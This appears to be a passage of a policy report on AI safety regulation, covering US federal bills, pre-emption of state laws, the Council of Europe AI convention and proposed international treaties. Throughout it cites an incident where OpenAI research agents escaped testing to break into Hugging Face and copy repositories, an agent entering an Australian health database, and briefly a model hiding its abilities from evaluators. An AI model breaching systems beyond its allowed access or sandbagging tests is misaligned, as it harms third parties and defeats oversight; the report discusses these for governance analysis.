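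If Hugging Face sued, it would have less trouble proving cause, because the investigators traced the intrusion to OpenAI's agents. The harder part would be showing a large loss, since the attack did not interrupt its service and the agents copied only a few repositories. For a victim like this, damages might barely cover the cost of going to court. Suits can still reveal evidence, because a court can make a company hand over internal messages that no reporting law covers. But if the company settles first, it may never have to make them public.

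## Which further laws have been proposed?

State fines for breaking an AI safety law are small, and no American AI safety law gives a regulator an express power to stop a dangerous model. Members of Congress have drafted several bills to change this, but none has passed. Some would turn the states' rules on disclosure and incident reports into federal law. Others would require official tests before release, make companies pay for harm, or ban the most powerful AI. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected AI bills, listed only one as enacted by mid-June, the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

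### Federal rules on disclosure and incidents

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Its safety rules resemble those of California, New York and Illinois, and Trahan's office writes in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the aim is to apply the states' standards nationwide. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules alongside the US attorney general, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

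The draft would add some protection for whistleblowers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, it would cover contractors, whom California leaves out, and let workers who suffered retaliation claim double back pay. But it would protect only people who report a violation of federal AI law, so someone who warned of a danger that no law forbids would still be at risk of retaliation.

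On 23 July the sponsors introduced the draft's main safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, without the whistleblower section. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier, and Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). On the same day as the FRONTIER Act, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which focuses on shutting systems down.

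| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in revenue; smaller ones publish basic reports | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger spenders | Operators of systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year |
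| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days |
| Who enforces it | Federal and state attorneys general | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general | Department of Homeland Security |
| Power to stop a model | Only through a court | Yes, by emergency order | Yes, by emergency order |
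| Maximum penalty | $1 million a day | $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an emergency order |
| Status in early December 2026 | Never formally introduced | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it | In committee |

The FRONTIER Act would correct a weakness in Illinois's audits, which test only whether a company followed its own framework. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every framework. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed private verifier. The verifier would judge at least every six months whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including for models used only in-house.

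The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is lenient. A model that would probably save 100 lives through better medical diagnoses could pass even if it had a 10% chance of causing a disaster that killed 500 people, because the expected loss is 50 lives. Regulators could set a stricter minimum, but the definition does not require one.

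The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would last at most 45 days, and the company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it. Each later order would last up to 90 days and would need a new finding.

OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under the FRONTIER Act if the research model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The state laws count a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, but the bill drops that condition. An emergency order would have been much harder to justify, because the bill's threshold for a catastrophe is as high as California's and the evidence in June was an improvised message board.

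The Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the break-in that helped to prompt it. The Act covers systems that companies offer to others, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it excludes incidents during structured testing. For systems in use, its main requirement is that operators keep a working way to shut them down.

### Testing before release

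OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026. It would build on the three state laws by requiring safety frameworks, yearly outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and it would override state laws on the same risks. Before public release, the most capable models would also have to undergo tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that now tests models by voluntary agreement. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

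Khan (2026) reviewed each provision of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan's main objection is that the testing requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest, because a delay in testing would automatically allow the release. Giving CAISI a limited extension would reduce this problem. Khan also objects that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Such definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

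Khan also questions the plan to build a market of private assessors. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could assess them directly, probably sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. This is a good argument if the government can hire the staff. CAISI receives $15 million a year, and even the $100 million proposed in the Obernolte and Trahan draft would have to cover secure computers and salaries for experts whom AI companies pay very well.

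OpenAI's blueprint would require companies to report incidents "involving deployed models". Unless "deployed" includes models under test, the blueprint would not have required OpenAI to report most of what its agents did at Hugging Face the following month. It also calls for "enforceable consequences" but sets no fines.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would impose a stricter testing requirement. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models before putting them on the market. The bill has not become law. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would go further and let the government block or reverse a release that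 failed its tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

Neither a power to block releases nor a power to withdraw models would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. To cover such cases, a law would have to require companies to test a dangerous model, or at least set up safe conditions for testing it, before running it in-house.

### Liability for harm

A liability law makes a company pay if its system causes harm, which gives it a reason to look for dangers early. Regulators don't have to decide in advance what makes a system safe. The leading federal example is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. That would settle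 the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product, but victims would still have to prove that the system caused their injuries. The bill has not become law either.

OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors", which would shield companies from lawsuits, and would keep companies accountable for severe harms. Khan objects that most liability rules depend on how a company behaved, and that a rule limited to severe harms could leave victims of lesser harms with nothing. A workable law would have to state how careful a company must be, who can sue, and whether following the safety rules counts as a defence.

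Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, most firms might refuse work that could expose them to billions of dollars in damages. But the immunity would also remove a reason to be strict with a paying client. The Commerce Department could still revoke a verifier's licence, so verifiers' strictness would depend heavily on how readily it did so.

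Liability works best for harms that a company can pay for. It cannot compensate the victims of a disaster that bankrupts the developer.

### A ban on superintelligence

The most restrictive proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, presented on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

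A ban on superintelligence has to work before anyone builds it, because by the time tests confirmed that a finished model was superintelligent, the danger would already exist. Regulators would need a warning sign they could measure during development, and OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about which measure to use. A low limit could block useful and fairly safe systems, while a high one could fail to stop a dangerous one in time. OpenAI's proposed limits would rise as safety methods improved, but a permanent ban could not loosen in this way unless Congress changed the law.

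The proposed department could be useful even without the ban. The other bills would spread AI oversight across the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, which would compete for the same few experts. A single department would bring those experts together. But it would take time to build. Khan warned about CAISI that new agencies often disappoint when they take on several unfamiliar jobs at once, and that warning would apply even more to a new department.

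### Should federal law replace state laws?

Pre-emption, a federal law's power to displace state laws on the same subject, has caused more conflict than any safety rule in these bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs Congress or the courts to block one.

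The June draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate AI development for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic risk in three areas: transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of what the clause is aimed at, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws.

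The best argument for pre-emption is that a company trains a model once and sells it in every state, so one strict state can set the rules for the whole country, and two states can make conflicting demands. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave an example of conflicting rules at a debate on 1 December. He said that some laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The policy analyst Dean Ball has written a model statute that would give the federal government authority over AI developers and leave states their power over how AI is used.

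But that example concerns children's online safety, and the FRONTIER Act would leave state laws protecting minors in place. The three state laws on frontier models are so alike that a company could mostly satisfy all of them by following the strictest. The conflict could become more serious if many more states passed their own laws.

Opponents of pre-emption reply that the states acted while Congress did not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said in the same debate that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". He was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the June draft's freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They feared that companies would use the clause in court to challenge state laws more widely.

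Khan also notes that a law can cancel state rules in a day, but a new federal regulator needs years to write standards and hire staff. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the duty to hire a verifier would start later. If pre-emption began as soon as the bill became law, California's rules, which already work, would end well before their replacements applied.

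Trahan has since moved towards the states' position. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version with what she calls "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. If the federal deadline for incident reports were 72 hours, a state's 24-hour deadline would stand and California's 15-day deadline would not. It would be harder to judge whether a state law was stricter if it set a shorter deadline but covered fewer companies. Courts would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single clauses, and Trahan has not yet published the text, which might settle the question.

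A federal floor would leave some differences between states. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued at the debate that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. This would give companies most of the uniformity they want, because states would have less reason to add rules. It looks like the better compromise while state laws remain so similar, though it would do little to stop a state that wanted much stricter limits.

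### Objections to strict laws

One objection is that strict laws slow useful work. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that pre-empting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate uses CCIA's own assumptions about adoption. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act reply that it covers only a handful of companies and spares start-ups. The burden also differs greatly between the Act's duties. An incident report takes a few hours of work, while a compulsory test could delay every major release if the tester had too few staff.

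A second objection is that the United States would lose ground to China. Houchin warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The FRONTIER Act would cover any company that does business in the United States and develops a large enough model, so a Chinese company would have the same duties there. The bill would not cover a model built and used only in China. But China already requires a security assessment for AI services that could influence public opinion, so companies there face official checks too. The objection is weak against reporting duties, which hardly slow a developer down, and much stronger against a ban that only one country adopts.

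Thresholds also become outdated. The FRONTIER Act uses the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which already excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Officials would review the bill's thresholds every two years but could only raise them. Raising them would keep small developers exempt as computing became cheaper, but would not cover powerful models that need less compute. The Kill Switch Act's threshold is $100 million in training costs, so if the price of compute halved, a company could use twice as much before the law applied.

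The FRONTIER Act's spending tests identify serious developers better than the state laws do. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would count as large under the Act and small under the state laws. But the Act would exempt a company with no revenue from the heavier duties, however much it spent. Thresholds based on what a model can do would fix more of these problems, if regulators and companies could agree on how to test models.

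The last main objection is capture, in which regulated companies gain control over their regulator. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements together with the developers it would assess. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark for AI that improves itself also defines what counts as dangerous, so even a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's preferences. Large firms can also afford audits that would strain a new company's budget. The FRONTIER Act would set conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers and require a yearly report to Congress on their independence. Publishing the test methods and leaving the final decision to government staff would also help, but the government will still need to hire people from the companies it oversees.

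### Prospects in Congress

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before then. Other sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress where Democrats hold both houses.

Democrats will not have enough votes to act alone. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their new majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

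There is a real chance that Trump would veto a strict law. The executive order he signed in early June relies on voluntary reviews of frontier models before release. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The White House has also opposed Republicans' bills. In February it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI safety bill. The bill then failed, although its thresholds and 15-day deadline resembled California's.

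Trump may accept disclosure rules more readily if they come with pre-emption, which the administration has sought for a year. But pre-emption could cost votes in both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Lieu would reject a bill that stopped states from setting stricter rules. Trahan may go ahead with the revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

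The states may act first. In the November elections Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce the Utah bill in the coming session.

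## Which treaties have been signed or proposed?

A country's laws cannot reach an AI model that a company builds and uses only in another country, so governments must agree with one another to cover such models. They have signed one treaty written specifically for AI, and it is not yet in force. Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements, but no government has adopted them.

### The Framework Convention

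The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its members spent two years negotiating an AI treaty with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council adopted the treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September.

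The convention deals more with rights and political institutions than with accidents involving powerful models. States that join must take legal or other measures against the risks of AI, in proportion to their severity and likelihood. Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* also lists duties to protect elections, keep public debate open to citizens and safeguard children's healthy development. States must consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but the convention does not name any. Its wording is so broad that one state could comply by adopting a detailed statute like the EU's AI Act and another by adopting a few short rules.

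The duties in the Council of Europe's AI convention apply in full only to public bodies and companies that work with AI on their behalf, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. Each state chooses how to address risks from other companies. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the convention's main chapters to private firms too. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" instead, and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, according to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

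Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit, and a bank uses the same software to decide who gets a loan. Every state in the convention would have to apply the convention's rules to the city. Norway would also apply them to the bank, while another state could regulate the bank under its consumer law, as long as that fitted the convention's purpose.

The convention would have had little bearing on the Hugging Face break-in even if the United States had ratified it, because OpenAI was not working for a public body. The convention also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Copying four code repositories is a weak example of such interference.

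On 23 October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories to the convention, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, after the European Parliament approved ratification by 455 votes to 101. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories would have to ratify, including at least three of the 15 member states that have signed. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four governments had ratified it on 24 October, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

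Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, summarises the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for the delay. Ratifying a treaty is often harder than signing it because it can require a vote in parliament, legal reviews and new domestic rules. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which will interpret the convention and monitor how states carry it out once it is in force. The Conference is not a court and cannot punish anyone, but its views could gradually limit what governments feel free to do at home while their competitors accept no similar duties. The EU had less to fear because its AI Act already covered much of what the convention requires.

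Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a binding text that so far works mainly as a signal. Governments improve their reputations by signing and put off the burden of complying. Signing has some legal effect, since international law forbids a signatory to defeat a treaty's object and purpose before it ratifies. But the convention contains so few specific requirements that a government would have to do something drastic to breach that rule.

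### Talks on autonomous weapons

The Framework Convention does not cover national defence, so states discuss military AI elsewhere. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

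These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering and had 128 parties in 2024. Its members normally decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The experts will also face a choice between a full ban, as in Siafakas's oath for researchers, and a ban only on use against people, as in Gams's. The narrower ban has a better chance of consensus, but armies would then have to show that a system built to destroy vehicles does not also attack people.

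### The leaders' call

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on frontier AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 first signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya.

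The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes.

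The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories of the world leaders' statement calling for global oversight of frontier AI models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not define capability levels. More than 30 leaders had endorsed it by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), but the United States and China, which have the most capable AI developers, still mattered most.

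Australia's case shows why a country without such a developer might want an international rule. Two days after the call, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government database of health statistics. Australia can investigate an intrusion like this afterwards, but it cannot send a regulator into an American company to check how the company isolates its tests.

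The call's first demand would not have prevented such an accident, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened during tests. More testing before deployment could cause more escapes unless companies also had to seal the test environments. The demand for shared incident reports fits the case better, since Hugging Face did not know for several days whose agents had attacked it.

cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports a sharper criticism from Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch. He argued that politicians have lost control of companies rather than of a technology. A worldwide agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on as before. In his view, the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European law and the laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or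 fines in the billions. His point about time is strong, although a government can enforce its laws and negotiate at once.

Some of the call's signatories could also help bring the Framework Convention into force. Canada, Iceland, Moldova and Norway have signed both, and if all four ratified the convention, it would have the five ratifications it needs, including three from member states of the Council of Europe.

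### The United States and China at the UN

On 23 September, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for international security because it makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the United States and China as taking opposite positions. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the meeting that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance."

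The same account also mentions a narrow deal between the two governments on AI incidents. In July 2026, China announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 countries, according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026). The organization is meant to help developing countries adopt and build AI, so joining it would not commit a state to limits on dangerous models.

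In November the European Parliament called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, modelled on the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution passed by 405 votes to 133. The resolution cannot start negotiations by itself, because the Parliament does not conduct the EU's foreign policy.

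### Four proposals compared

Four proposals show how much further a treaty, or something less formal than a treaty, could go.

| Proposal | Who would join | What it would forbid | Who would decide | Would it reach systems in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | Training above set limits; research that leads towards superintelligence | A new international agency | Barely; existing models could stay in use |
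| Conditional treaty | At least the United States and China | Unsafe development, once evaluators find the risk unacceptable | A network of AI safety institutes | Mainly training |
| Standards body | Any willing states | Whatever the members agree to forbid in their national laws | The members together | Yes, if the standards cover use |
| Conditional market access | Middle powers such as India, Japan and Brazil | Selling AI in their markets without tests and audits | The governments of those markets | Yes, for products sold there |

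### A halt on the way to superintelligence

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop dangerous AI advances until development can continue safely. People could still use current AI systems that are safe.

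MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a finished system met that definition, so the draft bans earlier steps in development. It treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's intentions.

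| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The state reports the run in advance; the agency can examine it and order a pause |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

These limits are very low. MIRI would ban training at a tenth of the compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and at a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. A thousand of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip, would reach the limit in less than 12 days at full speed, since each can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in the format that the draft uses for counting. Today's leading developers have far more chips than that. MIRI calls its numbers best guesses that need more study.

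A new International Superintelligence Agency would apply the rules. Every state in the treaty would have one vote in the agency's general conference, but a 15-member council would make most of the important decisions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats on this council, and other states would elect the remaining ten. Unlike in the Security Council, no member would have a veto. The agency's director could change the training limits at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could meet with only ten members, so six votes could decide whether to keep the change, even if the United States or China objected.

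The agency would have 30 days to respond when a state reported a planned training run. Silence would count as approval, as under OpenAI's blueprint for an American law, but the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked. This removes the weakness that Khan found in the blueprint, but an understaffed agency could hold up harmless work for months. States could appeal against excessive delays. The council could also vote by a two-thirds majority to exempt whole fields, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety evaluations.

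Limits on compute would not be enough, because training methods keep improving. If new methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want legal bans on research that advances towards superintelligence and on research that would make the agreement harder to verify. An example of the second kind would be research on how to train one large model on many small, scattered groups of chips.

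The research bans would affect more people than the training limits. The draft's definition of frontier methods includes the design of models, the preparation of data and the algorithms used in training, but not ways of prompting a finished model. A mathematician who never used a data centre might therefore break the law by publishing a faster training algorithm. The NeurIPS code, in contrast, encourages researchers to share their code. A workable treaty would need a quick way for scientists to check whether a project was legal before starting it.

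The draft does little about systems already in use. A state could not deploy a superintelligence, but companies could keep running the models they had, connect them to new tools and retrain them a little. The treaty would have kept OpenAI from creating the research model in the Hugging Face attack if training it took more than 10²⁴ operations, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from running a badly isolated hacking test on an older model.

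Such an agreement would mean giving up useful abilities that larger models might bring, ending the American lead in AI and hurting companies and investors. How serious these losses seem depends on whether one accepts the draft's preamble, which presents superintelligence as a threat to everybody's life. Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that new methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

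### A pause with a trigger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which governments would agree now on when to stop AI development. This might appeal to governments that are unsure about the danger. Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and internal management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk became unacceptable. Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands, had earlier described the trigger as AI coming too close to escaping human control. He wanted the treaty to include at least the United States and China.

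The condition makes the treaty easier to sign. A government that considers loss of control implausible would expect the pause never to happen, so it would be promising little beyond the audits. A government that fears loss of control would get rivals to commit in advance, which is better than hoping they will negotiate calmly in an emergency.

The trigger then becomes the difficult part. Suppose three institutes examine the same model. Each has a 20% chance of missing a real danger and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model, and their mistakes are independent.

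| Institutes needed for a pause | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of pausing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Any two | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

If all three institutes had to agree, the treaty would miss almost half of the real dangers. If one were enough, it would stop more than a quarter of safe models, and governments would suspect one another of raising alarms to hold back a competitor. Requiring two of the three looks like the best choice here, but the table is optimistic because it treats the institutes' mistakes as independent. A model that recognised the tests and hid its abilities would probably fool all three.

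The treaty also depends on the institutes keeping safety as their purpose. The American institute has moved towards national security and competitiveness under Trump, according to Perfil. Such an institute would find it hard to recommend a pause that China might exploit.

MIRI's objection to smaller first steps also applies to a pause triggered by evidence of danger. MIRI doubts that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late, and a trigger is useful only if the evidence arrives in time. Evidence that a trained model is dangerous arrives after the model exists, so a pause would prevent the next one but leave the first with its developer. The treaty would need another rule on whether the developer could keep using that first model.

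### A standards body without inspectors

Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in December that he saw little hope of the United States and China soon agreeing on a binding treaty about the pace of AI. He proposed a standards body that governments could set up within months.

His main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries created it in 1989 through a short paragraph in a declaration, without a treaty. It assesses whether each country's laws and regulators are effective, rather than sending inspectors into banks, and puts countries that fall short on a grey list or a black list. Banks that deal with a blacklisted country face extra checks and large legal risks, so many stay away. The organisation has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries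 and territories have promised to apply its standards.

An AI body could work similarly. Its members would agree on standards and write them into their own laws. The standards might prohibit models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require companies to accept monitoring and outside evaluations. They might also allow AI systems to build their successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop the process. The body would certify countries that met the standards and list those that did not. Members could refuse to trade AI products and chips with listed countries.

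This model could include systems in use more easily than a limit on training could, because national regulators could apply the standards to anything their own laws cover. It could also change quickly. Trager points out that the financial body adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

He argues that the body could check whether a country had adopted a standard by reading its laws. For example, it would not need to visit California to learn whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. That question has no simple answer, however, because some states require such reports and no federal AI safety law does. Reading a law also reveals little about whether anybody enforces it. The financial body examines how well regulators work as well as what the statutes require, and an AI body would have to do the same.

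The comparison with finance is weakest on how an AI body would get started. The United States and France championed the financial body, and its members now include every major financial centre, so a country that stays out loses access to them. An AI body that started without the United States and China would be asking its members to restrict trade with the two countries that supply the best models. Trager responds that other countries control essential parts of the supply chain. The Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, Germany makes their optics and South Korea makes memory. He thinks the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

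That is plausible for a modest standard, such as incident reporting, because joining would cost less than a trade dispute. It is doubtful for a standard that would slow down American companies, because the Netherlands also depends on American customers, software and military protection.

### Access to markets in exchange for tests

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr argue in an essay, which PYMNTS summarises, that companies' voluntary promises are not enough and that middle powers can fill the gap. They propose starting without either superpower. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states would let AI companies into their combined market only if the companies met agreed safety requirements, including tests before deployment and independent audits.

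Combining the markets matters because a company may leave a small one rather than comply. Suppose the tests and audits cost a company $500 million a year, and it makes a profit of $200 million a year in each of six countries. If only one country required them, the company would lose less by leaving. If all six required the same ones, leaving would cost it $1.2 billion a year, so it would comply. Six different sets of tests would weaken this effect, because the company would have to pay for each set.

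LaForge and Orr want middle powers to agree on a shared agenda and clear "red lines" for frontier AI before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Their proposal doesn't need American or Chinese signatures, and each government can use the power it already has over products sold on its territory, as the EU does with its AI Act. The governments would also share testing laboratories and a common system for reporting incidents, which would help countries that could not afford their own.

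The proposal covers systems in use only if companies sell them. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so it would never have needed permission to sell it. The coalition could close this gap by also auditing how companies run their laboratories, and denying access to companies that don't allow this. The US government would see that as foreign governments regulating American research.

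### Objections to global control

Kratsios objects to any international body governing AI. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an article in the opinion newsletter The Dossier, makes this argument at greater length, criticizing the AI employees who asked for an international effort to control the pace of development. It argues that a committee would have to decide which advances were too dangerous, that its members would probably be experts who already agreed with the proposal, and that Americans would have no direct say over them.

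This objection is strongest against MIRI's agency, whose council could outvote the United States on a question that shaped its whole economy. The United States would first have to consent to the treaty, which would require the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting and therefore support from both parties. The objection is much weaker against Trager's body, which would let Americans write and enforce their own rules. But a country might have little practical freedom to ignore the standards if doing so put it on a blacklist, and Kratsios would presumably call that pressure global governance.

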